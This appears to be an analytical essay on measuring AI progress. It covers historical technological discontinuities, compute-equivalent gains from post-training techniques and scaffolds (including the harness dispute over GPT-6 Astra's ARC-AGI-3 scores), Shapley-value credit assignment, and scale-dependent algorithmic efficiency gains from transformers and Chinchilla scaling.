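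Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with great profit potential, but he offers exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the original design of Bitcoin. Wheels and suitcases had both existed for a long time, so the example fits the premises very well. But far less research effort goes into luggage than into AI, so a good idea is easier to overlook there. His better example is the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics that has long carried a million-dollar prize. The failures so far don't show that the proof must be complicated, because an idea can be simple to state and still very hard to find.

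Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, found none of the arguments for a jump especially compelling. But she suspected she was missing something, because many people who had thought about the matter gave a sudden takeoff a substantial probability.

### What happened in other technologies

The historical record can be used to estimate how often such jumps occur. AI Impacts (2019) collected around ninety suggestions of possibly discontinuous change, many of them from answers to questions on Facebook and Quora, and turned the more promising ones into 21 case studies covering 38 trends. It found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, including 39 of more than a hundred. Many of these were departures from sparse or irregular trends. Only ten events caused a robust discontinuity of more than a hundred years. The table shows the group's estimates of the size of these discontinuities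 and the circumstances that Grace reports.

| Event | Size in years | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | over 1,000 | Start of a rapid series of taller pyramids |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 | Telegraphs already worked on land |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | about 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | 1,335 | Replaced the failed first cable |
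| Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 | Possibly feasible earlier but not worth building |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | Planes reached the necessary range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | over 100 | New design theory and a very valuable crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | about 7,000 | New source of energy and a huge project |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | about 500 | Rockets reached the necessary range |
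| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | 140 | New class of materials |

Nuclear fission and the new superconductor come closest to being cases where a single missing component held back progress. In both, one discovery in basic science allowed performance in a range that earlier methods had not reached. Fission was still expensive to apply, as the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

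The two telegraphs, the flight and the missile look more like missing gears. Telegraphs, planes and rockets already existed, and each lacked only the means to cross an ocean. Any missile that crossed the Atlantic at that time would have caused a jump in speed, because an unpowered projectile needs a certain speed to travel that far. Grace calculates that speed as about 7,000 knots for the shortest route, ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth. The fastest earlier way to deliver a weapon across the Atlantic reached 288 knots. She thinks someone tracking the speed of rockets could plausibly have predicted the jump. All four events are records for crossing the Atlantic, so the width of the ocean created the threshold in the measure. The cables and the long-range aircraft also took years of work or repeated failures.

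The other four cases have no obvious single technical cause. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles up, but it carried a small payload and was only accurate enough to hit a city. Grace suggests that Germany accepted those drawbacks because it wanted a psychological weapon. A jump in one feature can come from a decision to sacrifice others.

The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, contained 32 of the 39 large discontinuities, while the six trends in how well a product did its main job contained none. This gives some support to AI Impacts' argument about effort, since people work hardest on the qualities they care about most. Penicillin's predecessor as a syphilis treatment seems to have been only slightly less effective, though much more unpleasant to take, and deaths from the disease showed no discontinuity of more than ten years.

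The investigation included two trends in AI, computer chess and image recognition, and neither had a discontinuity of more than ten years. The neural network AlexNet made a celebrated advance in image recognition in 2012, but AI Impacts had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with, so that case is weak evidence either way.

### Whether the base rate is too low

AI Impacts found at least one large, robust discontinuity in 32% of the trends it studied. It treats this as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, since it had picked trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities. But the figure could also be too low, because the group studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period. It also left out cases in which a measure first rises from zero, such as the number of scooters of a new brand. Supplying a missing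 component might well create an ability that nobody had measured before. AI Impacts answers that an important new ability would also cause a jump in some broader, older measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

AI Impacts had verified around five jumps of more than ten years' progress when it called the base rate of large jumps "extremely low". After the larger investigation, Grace wrote that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

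Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had suggested cases to AI Impacts, argued that estimates of about 5% for the chance of a big discontinuity were too low. He reviewed the histories of 50 technologies, which he considered a random enough sample, and judged that 12 (24%) plausibly contained a big discontinuity. If only a third of those survived closer study, the figure would be 8%. His ratings were quick judgements, and some are doubtful. He credited the European printing press partly to an overhang from Chinese printing, then marked this as probably wrong after a reader objected that Europeans had developed their methods independently.

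His 24% also covers a technology's entire history, while the missing-component argument usually concerns one moment, such as the arrival of AGI, so the rate per year is more relevant. The trends in AI Impacts' collection averaged about 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year, or roughly a 2% chance in any twenty-year period. But these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress on average, so a forecaster who expects AI to make a lot of progress in the next twenty years should put the chance of a large jump well above 2%.

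## Measuring a component's worth in training compute

A component's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement the component brings. A component with a gain of 5 on some test improves the score on that test as much as making the training run five times larger would. Researchers convert improvements into training compute because they can count it for any model. Test points are hard to compare, since five points on a mathematics exam may represent far more progress than five points on a general-knowledge quiz, and different components help with different tests. Forecasters can also express a jump in years of past progress, but that figure doesn't separate one component's contribution from everything else that changed.

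### The calculation

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the component, and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the same compute, add the component, and measure the new performance.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that a model without the component would need to reach that new performance.
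4. Divide C′ by C.

Every model in the comparison should balance size and training data to get the most from its compute. If the larger models waste compute, extra compute looks less useful than it is, and the component looks more valuable than it is.

One of the survey's examples comes from OpenAI, whose researchers worked on mathematical word problems in 2021. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-3 to act as a verifier, which estimates how likely a proposed solution is to be correct. The original model then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the system submitted the one that the verifier rated highest. With this help, a GPT-3 model of about 6.7 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter version, which had fine-tuning on correct solutions but no verifier. Both models had read 300 billion tokens in pretraining, so the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives:

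C = 6 × (6.7 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

C′ > 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

C′ ÷ C > 26

The result is a lower bound because the small model did better than the large one, so a model without a verifier would have needed more than 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP to match the small model.

Often no such pair of models exists, and researchers have to assume a curve relating compute to score. OpenAI later trained verifiers on human judgements of each step in a solution, rather than only on the final answer, which raised the score by about 8 points. In the same project, about 200 times more pretraining compute had raised the score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points, the step-by-step judgements gave the same gain as multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

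Estimates like this can be badly wrong. Google's Minerva is its PaLM model fine-tuned on scientific papers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, so the fine-tuning was worth at least a 67-fold increase in training compute. Fitting a curve to PaLM's scores gives an estimate of 1,700-fold, or 1.2 million-fold if Minerva also generates many answers and submits the most common one. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these fitted figures implausibly high, and the lower bound is easier to defend.

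The ratio is also specific to the scale at which it was measured. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) finds that an algorithm's gain can depend on how much compute the model uses.

### The 2023 survey of post-training techniques

Davidson's group used the measure to compare five kinds of post-training technique. The first teaches a model to use tools such as a web browser. The second changes the prompt, for example by adding solved examples. The third, scaffolding, uses programs that organise the model's work into steps or divide it among several copies. The fourth generates many solutions and chooses between them, and the fifth produces better data for fine-tuning.

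The group took fourteen examples from published papers rather than running its own experiments. Where it could, it looked for a smaller model with the technique that beat a larger one without it. Most of the gains were equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 5, and some by more than 20. Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute, although Minerva's took about 10%.

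The table gives the survey's figures for four techniques. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt includes worked examples that lead the model to reason step by step. Toolformer is a model that learned to call five tools, including a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. InstructGPT is GPT-3 fine-tuned on examples of people following instructions, then trained with reinforcement learning based on human ratings.

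| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Verification | Over 26 on mathematical word problems | About 0.05% | 200 |
| InstructGPT | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.31% | 1 |

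All four took little compute to apply, but verification took a lot to run, since the system had to write 100 solutions and then rate them all. That is practical for someone who wants to solve a single hard problem, but may not be for a company with millions of users. AlphaCode, a programming system from DeepMind, shows how far running compute can replace training compute. Its 300-million-parameter version, with a million candidate programs per problem, beat a version that took 100 times more compute to train but had only 1,000 candidates. The gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 100-fold, but it required 1,000 times as many candidates.

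The survey counts compute but not labour. The step-by-step judgements for OpenAI's verifier added only about 0.001% to training compute, but people had to label 800,000 steps. Even at five seconds each, the labelling would take more than 1,100 hours.

Some of the estimated gains are probably too high. The figure for chain-of-thought prompting comes from PaLM, whose largest version had too little training data for its size. When the group repeated the estimate with models that were probably better balanced, it found gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight tests. Most of these tests involved little mathematics, which may also explain part of the difference. For ordinary questions, the lower figures are a better guide. Toolformer's figure may also be too high. Toolformer beat GPT-3, a larger model, but its base model came from a different developer and differed from GPT-3 in more than size,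 so the tools may not account for the whole gap.

Selection bias affects the whole survey. People who publish a new technique have a reason to choose tests on which it does well, and they are more likely to compare it with a bigger model if they expect the technique to do better. Many of the survey's figures are lower bounds, which works in the opposite direction, but there is no reason to think the two effects cancel.

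*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that nearly all the techniques in the survey date from 2022 and 2023, a short period for estimating a trend. The survey also predates o1 and its successors, for which Epoch AI later made a separate estimate.

### A gain of 3,900 on one test and none on another

InstructGPT shows why a component doesn't have a single compute-equivalent gain. When human judges compared its answers with other models' answers, fine-tuning on examples improved its results more than a 30-fold increase in model size would have. Reinforcement learning then improved them more than a further 130-fold increase would have. Davidson and colleagues multiplied the two figures to get a compute-equivalent gain of over 3,900.

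No one observed that gain directly. The largest GPT-3 model in the comparison had only about 130 times as many parameters as the smallest, so the figure depends on multiplying the gains from two separate comparisons, and gains from different components do not always multiply. Reinforcement learning had also trained the model to satisfy the judges' preferences, so this was the test on which it was most likely to do well.

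The gain was over 130 on a test of truthfulness and two tests of summarising. InstructGPT did little or no better than GPT-3 on many other language tests, whereas extra training compute tends to improve performance on a wide range of tasks. A gain of 3,900 on instructions therefore doesn't mean InstructGPT was as good overall as a GPT-3 with 3,900 times the compute.

Averaging the gains doesn't solve the problem, because the average depends on which tests the researcher chooses. Suppose a component has a gain of 3,900 on a test of following instructions and a gain of 1 (no improvement) on nine other tests. The ordinary average is about 391, and the geometric mean, which is more usual for ratios, is 2.3. Replacing one of the nine with a second test of following instructions that has the same gain of 3,900 would raise the geometric mean to 5.2, although the component would be no better.

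*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training techniques improve efficiency by a factor of three each year. This figure may be useful for rough planning, but any overall rate depends on which tasks it covers and how much weight each one gets.

### GPT-6 Astra and the software around it

One comparison shows how much a score can depend on software that leaves the model unchanged. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player must work out the rules and the goal of each game by trying things, without instructions. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people, who can solve all the games. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

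The difference lay in the harness, the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes its moves back. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed for long tasks. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a conversation when it becomes too long.

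| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the adapter raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost of the test from about $26,000 to $17,000. Techniques with large gains in Davidson's survey tended to cost more, either in fine-tuning or in running the model, but the adapter saved money because Astra did not have to work out the same things repeatedly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

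Astra's parameters were the same in both tests, so the adapter did not teach it to play. The model could already solve nearly all the games if it kept track of its earlier thinking, but the test with the Standard harness showed only part of that ability.

The software explains only part of the improvement. OpenAI had already tried the same two features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI ran this test itself, and Astra's scores come from different games. Even with these features, Sol scored well below Astra without them. When both models used the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

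News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that its own coverage did so without mentioning the harnesses. That 92-point gap reflects changes in both the model and the software. On the Standard harness, changing only the model accounts for 55 points. The remaining 37 points measure what the software added to Astra's score, and Sol might have gained a different amount on the same games. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation calls the model a "meaningful step change". The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

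OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which harness gives the fairer score. OpenAI argues that its models learn in training to rely on their earlier reasoning and that its products preserve that reasoning. The harness that ARC Prize used for Sol discarded it after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. ARC Prize replied that official scores use a standard set-up, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the unresolved question is whether the test used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it did, the standard set-up was less neutral than it appeared. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, with labels, which seems right because a buyer wants to know different things from a researcher comparing models.

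OpenAI's argument also limits what the comparison can show about memory as a component. A model that has learned to depend on its earlier reasoning may do unusually badly without it. A model trained to work from written notes alone might show a much smaller difference. The adapter also changes both reasoning retention and compaction, so Astra's scores don't show how much each contributed.

These scores cannot be converted into a compute-equivalent gain either. That would require testing versions of Astra trained with different amounts of compute, all on the Standard harness. The test is also saturated, with a score of 99.9%.

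More elaborate software doesn't always help. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that can use tools. ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, made the most tool calls and took the longest. Yet it gave one of Anthropic's Opus models its best accuracy on the easiest questions, 83%, and the extra structure of the other scaffolds often didn't bring a matching gain. The adapter probably helped Astra so much because it gave the model a record of its own thinking, which it had lost and needed for the games.

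### When no amount of compute would be enough

The calculation fails if C′ does not exist. Suppose a test score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute until it reaches 50, then stops rising. A model trained with 10²² FLOP scores 30. A component that raises its score to 40 has a compute-equivalent gain of 10, and one that raises it to 50 has a gain of 100. If a component raises the score to 51, its gain cannot be calculated, because no amount of compute would bring a model without the component to 51.

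Davidson's group ran into a version of this problem on a set of algebra questions called AQuA. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy by more than 10 points, but the formula gave the technique a gain of 0.05, equivalent to losing 95% of the training compute. This happened because the larger model did worse than the 52-billion-parameter one, so the fitted curve sloped downwards. A very high gain can be misleading for a similar reason, since it may mean only that extra compute does little to improve scores on that test.

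The problem is clearest with agents. A language model that can only produce text cannot run a program or open a web page, no matter how long it was trained. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no training-compute estimate for many scaffolds and suggested comparing agent designs with each other.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, faced the same difficulty with new capabilities. They held performance constant at the accuracy of AlexNet, the image-recognition network from 2012, and measured how much less compute later methods needed to reach it. By 2019, the best method needed 44 times less. This factor is sensitive to small changes in the accuracy to be matched. If AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, its accuracy would have been 78.8% instead of 79.1%, and the factor would have been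 30.

A more serious limitation is that the measurement starts with AlexNet. No earlier system had reached its accuracy, so the 44-fold improvement leaves out whatever AlexNet contributed. Including that contribution would require estimating how much compute older methods would have needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, if they could have matched it at all.

Hernandez and Brown give the board game Go as another example. They suggest that simply scaling up DQN, a learning system DeepMind introduced in 2013, to play Go as well as DeepMind's later program AlphaGo could easily have needed 1,000 times more compute. This is an informed guess, as nobody has tried it. If AlphaGo is instead compared with a program that searches through every possible game, the factor is too astronomical to be informative. They conclude that creating new capabilities probably accounts for more of AI's progress than the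 efficiency gains researchers can observe. If so, compute-equivalent gains will tend to miss the components that mattered most.

In such cases, they advise plotting performance against compute with and without the component and comparing the whole curves. The comparison shows whether the component shifts the curve by a steady amount or raises performance to a level that the older method never approaches.

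Some theory also addresses whether extra training can replace a scaffold. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes experiments in which models were trained to imitate a system with a scaffold and then tested without the scaffold. Models the same size as the one inside the scaffold performed worse than the full system. Larger models, longer chains of thought and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap.

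The paper's formal argument concerns models that write little reasoning before they answer. Such a model does a fixed number of steps in sequence, which restricts it to a class of problems called TC⁰. Deciding whether a route connects two points in a network belongs to another class, NL. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some NL problems lie outside TC⁰. If they are right, a scaffold that searches the network step by step can solve the route problem at sizes that defeat any given model limited to short reasoning. Real tests contain problems of limited size, however, so a large enough model might match the scaffold on a particular test. The compute-equivalent gain would then be finite on that test but grow as the problems became larger.

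### The cost of discovery

A compute-equivalent gain also leaves out the compute used to find the component. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates this for 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Each estimate adds up the compute for all the experiments in the innovation's original paper.

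The experiments behind the transformer, one of the most important discoveries in AI, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One modern H100 chip running at 30% of peak speed could do that much arithmetic in about a day and a half. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning of Phi-4-reasoning, a very small post-training run by current standards, used roughly the same amount. The experiments for multi-token prediction, a 2024 method that trains a model to predict several tokens ahead, took 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 10,000 times as much as the transformer's. That is about an eighth of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute, based on Epoch AI's figures.

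Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible compute to develop. Most were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so their inventors could check that the results were as good without training a full model. Some still required a lot of hardware for a short time. Developing one method of spreading a training run across many chips, for example, took the equivalent of almost 500 H100s. A small laboratory may therefore lack the hardware to make a discovery that needs very little total compute.

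Among the other innovations, the compute used for each discovery has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. The compute that a dollar buys has grown by only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips don't explain the increase. If the trend continues, the typical innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. But the innovations vary widely, and Barnett calculates that about half of the 36 would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

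These figures understate the compute that went into the discoveries. They leave out failed experiments, the earlier research each paper built on, and most of the later work to check that a method still helped at larger scale. Barnett describes them as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, since they might have managed with less if chips had been scarce. The catalogue also excludes closed models and post-training. He thinks post-training experiments may have used less compute, though this could change as companies spend more on reinforcement learning. He suggests that future work should compare each innovation's compute-equivalent gain with the compute used to discover it, to show how much improvement developers get from research compute.

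## Dividing credit between components that depend on each other

A component's measured gain also depends on which other components the system already has. Suppose a system scores 10 on a test with neither component A nor component B, 12 with A alone, 11 with B alone and 40 with both.

| Order of arrival | Gain from A | Gain from B | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 2 | 28 | 30 |
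| B first, then A | 29 | 1 | 30 |
| Average of the two orders | 15.5 | 14.5 | 30 |

An ablation removes one component from the finished system, so it measures each component as if it had been added last. Here, ablations would attribute 29 points to A and 28 to B, a total of 57, although the actual gain was 30. Adding each component alone to the original system would produce gains totaling only 3 points.

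The averages in the last row are Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory. A component's Shapley value is its average gain over every order in which the components could be added. The values always add up to the total gain, and they don't depend on which component was added first. But they don't show what either component can do without the other. A adds 2 points alone and B adds 1, while the other 27 appear only when both are present. The Shapley values split those 27 points evenly by a fairness convention, which doesn't explain how the system works. For a developer who has neither component and can add only one, the relevant numbers are the single gains of 2 and 1.

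The averages also depend on how people count components. Suppose B consists of two parts that do nothing without each other. Listing those parts separately gives three components and lowers A's Shapley value from 15.5 to 11, although the system is the same.

People usually credit whatever changed last. They say that a match caused a fire, although the fire also needed oxygen. In a factory that keeps oxygen out of a chamber full of sparks, they would blame the leak that let the air in. Philosophers have long noted this habit of calling one necessary condition "the cause". If A had arrived in 2020 and B in 2023, the score would have jumped by 28 points in 2023, and B would have looked like the breakthrough. If the dates were reversed, A would have looked like the breakthrough. Crediting the later component would be accurate for that year's change, but a developer who added B to a system without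 A would gain only one point.

### The details behind PPO's success

Researchers in reinforcement learning credited one well-known algorithm with gains that came mostly from other changes. PPO (proximal policy optimization) dates from 2017 and refines an older algorithm, TRPO. Both try to change a model's behaviour in small steps, because feedback on its current behaviour is a poor guide to the effects of a large change. TRPO limits the size of each step directly, which takes a lot of computation. PPO uses a simpler rule called clipping, which removes the incentive to make an action much more or less likely than before. PPO scored higher than TRPO, and many people thought clipping was the reason.

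Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine further changes in the standard PPO code that the original paper barely described or left out. For example, the code rescaled the rewards, chose the network's starting parameters differently and sometimes shrank the adjustments as training went on. They tested both update rules with and without such changes on three tasks in which a program learns to move a simulated body, and trained at least 80 programs for each average score in the table. The last two rows give the Shapley values calculated from those scores.

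| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| PPO's rule without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| Shapley value of PPO's rule | 93 | 73 | −68 |
| Shapley value of the details | 408 | 397 | 288 |

The details account for more than 80% of PPO's lead over TRPO on Walker2d and Hopper. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details beat PPO with the details, so the details account for more than all of PPO's lead. The interaction between the two components also varied by task. On Walker2d, PPO's rule made no clear difference without the details but added 242 points with them. On Humanoid, the rule helped without the details and hurt with them.

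Engstrom and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to doubt clipping. Each update starts from the old behaviour, where clipping has no effect, so clipping can't stop the first step from going too far. In their experiments, PPO regularly exceeded the limit that clipping was supposed to enforce. When they removed clipping and tuned the details, PPO scored 831 on Humanoid, slightly above the standard version. They conclude that high performance doesn't require clipping. That seems right for Humanoid, but on Walker2d the score without clipping was 13% lower, too large a difference to attribute to chance.

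The comparison also has a flaw. The group searched for the best set of details for TRPO and gave it one extra detail, but used the standard set for PPO. "The details" were therefore not quite the same component in both cases, and TRPO may have had an advantage.

Even in this small field, the full calculation required too many tests, because each additional component doubles the number of combinations. The group tested all 16 combinations of four details, but covering all nine details would have meant testing 512. Developers of large language models usually have to rely on a few ablations.

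### Gains that do not multiply

Researchers who study the efficiency of language models usually assume that compute-equivalent gains multiply. If one change makes training twice as efficient and another makes it three times as efficient, the two together should make it six times as efficient. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that better pretraining methods had raised efficiency about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to work out which innovations could have produced such a large gain.

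One study ran ablations on a small transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replacing one modern component at a time with an older version, and compared how much compute each resulting model needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern component | What it does | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer, not after | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 |
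| AdamW optimiser | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Tells the model where each token stands | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation | Transforms the signals within each layer | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Vary the size of the adjustments during training | under 1.05 |

Each of these changes is worth less than a doubling of compute, and their combined gain is smaller than the table suggests. When the group reverted four of them at once and left the optimiser unchanged, the measured combined gain was 1.33, compared with the 3.55 predicted from their individual gains.

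The group also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward, while a transformer can draw directly on any earlier token. Multiplying the individual gains gives a prediction that the transformer is 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the same four changes, so it is not separate evidence of overlap. Factoring out those changes, by dividing 21.7 by 3.55 or 7.9 by 1.33, leaves a gain of about six for the step from the LSTM to an early transformer.

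The size of the shortfall also depends on the method. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Comparing individual training runs instead gives a combined gain of 2.7 for the four changes, much closer to the predicted 3.55. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the gains overlap, but weak evidence of how much they overlap.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that modern components suit one another. They compare an ablation to putting the engine of a Model T, Ford's early mass-market car, into a modern car. The engine might run worse than it did in the Model T, which would exaggerate how much engines have improved. For the same reason, ablations in the two-component example credited A and B with a combined 57 points.

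A similar case in image recognition is batch normalisation, which keeps a network's internal signals in a stable range. It had cut the compute needed to reach one level of accuracy by a factor of 14. But when Hernandez and Brown tried to divide up the 25-fold gain of a network called ShuffleNet, they credited a factor of 4.3 to its sparser connections, which left a factor of only 5.8 for batch normalisation and another innovation together. When they tried to train ShuffleNet without batch normalisation, it failed to learn at all. That ablation would make batch normalisation look indispensable, but they suspected that more careful starting parameters would have solved the problem.

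The gains from better data and better model design also overlap. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better models raised it 3.7-fold, which would multiply to a 44-fold gain. Measured together, they raised it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. In the same experiment, however, the two kinds of improvement contributed to test scores almost independently.

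Two components can be independent on one scale and not on another. If a system scores 10 with neither component, 20 with either one and 40 with both, each component doubles the score regardless of the order in which they are added. But measured in points, each adds 10 if it is added first and 20 if it is added second. The podcast's multipliers are also noisy, and some required extrapolation, so measurement error may account for part of the shortfall.

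### An advantage that grows with compute

The small gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured cannot explain a 22,000-fold improvement. They included published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, such as a factor of three for better datasets, and still reached a factor of only about 76, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained. They suspected that some innovations produce small gains in small models and much larger gains in big ones.

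To test this, they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. For each type, they fitted a curve relating the best loss to the training compute, C:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the loss that even the best possible model would have, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A is a constant, and α measures how quickly extra compute reduces the rest of the loss. The group found an α of 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer therefore rises as the transformer's compute to the power of 0.093 ÷ 0.067, or about 1.39. When the transformer gets 10 times as much compute, the LSTM needs about 24 times as much to match it, so the transformer's advantage grows 2.4-fold.

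The advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4, which takes much more training to reach. The group estimates that it was about 77-fold at the compute levels typical of 2017.

An early-style transformer, with the four later changes reverted, had an α of 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern transformer. Gundlach and colleagues treat these values as essentially the same, so they assume, as an approximation, that the later changes help equally at every scale. Taken literally, the difference would make those changes nearly twice as valuable at 2023 compute levels as at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

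The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model bigger. Under their rule, 10 times more compute means about 5.4 times more parameters and 1.9 times more text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. People call this Chinchilla scaling, after a model that DeepMind trained this way. The two rules differ more as compute grows, so switching to Chinchilla scaling saves more compute in larger training runs. Ho and colleagues estimate that it reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and 4 for one the size of PaLM.

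### Two changes and 88% of the log gains

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, they estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold over an LSTM.

Factors that multiply don't have natural percentage shares. The transformer's factor of 352 is only about a tenth of the total of 3,360, yet without it the total would fall to about 10. Logarithms solve this problem by turning multiplication into addition. Each change's share of the log gain is the logarithm of its factor divided by the logarithm of the total.

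| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of log gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the log gains. Most of the remaining 12% comes from the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. The group did not test this design and took the figure for its twofold gain from other studies.

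The table credits the transformer with a gain that it arguably shares with compute. At the smallest scale, moving from an LSTM to an early transformer gave a factor of about six. That factor rose to 352 only because developers used vastly more training compute. Architecture and compute are therefore like A and B in the two-component example, and the table measures the transformer as if it had been added last. Averaging the logarithms over both orders gives the transformer a factor of about 46, the square root of 6 × 352, and compute a factor of nearly 8.

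A bigger concern is the length of the extrapolation. At 40 tokens per parameter, the group's largest transformer took at most about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the 2023 figures extend the curves at least 60,000-fold. The result is very sensitive to the difference between the two values of α. When the group made that difference 25% larger or smaller while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they also let the curves move at that point, the total ranged from 17 to more than two million. The two main changes accounted for most of the gain in every version.

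The LSTM may also have been a weak baseline. The group tuned its learning rate and found that adding a second layer made it worse. But researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have hardly studied how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The LSTM's training signal travelled back through only 32 tokens at a time, which may have hurt its performance. On the other hand, no text in the experiment was longer than 128 tokens. Transformers may do better with long texts, so the experiment could also have understated their advantage.

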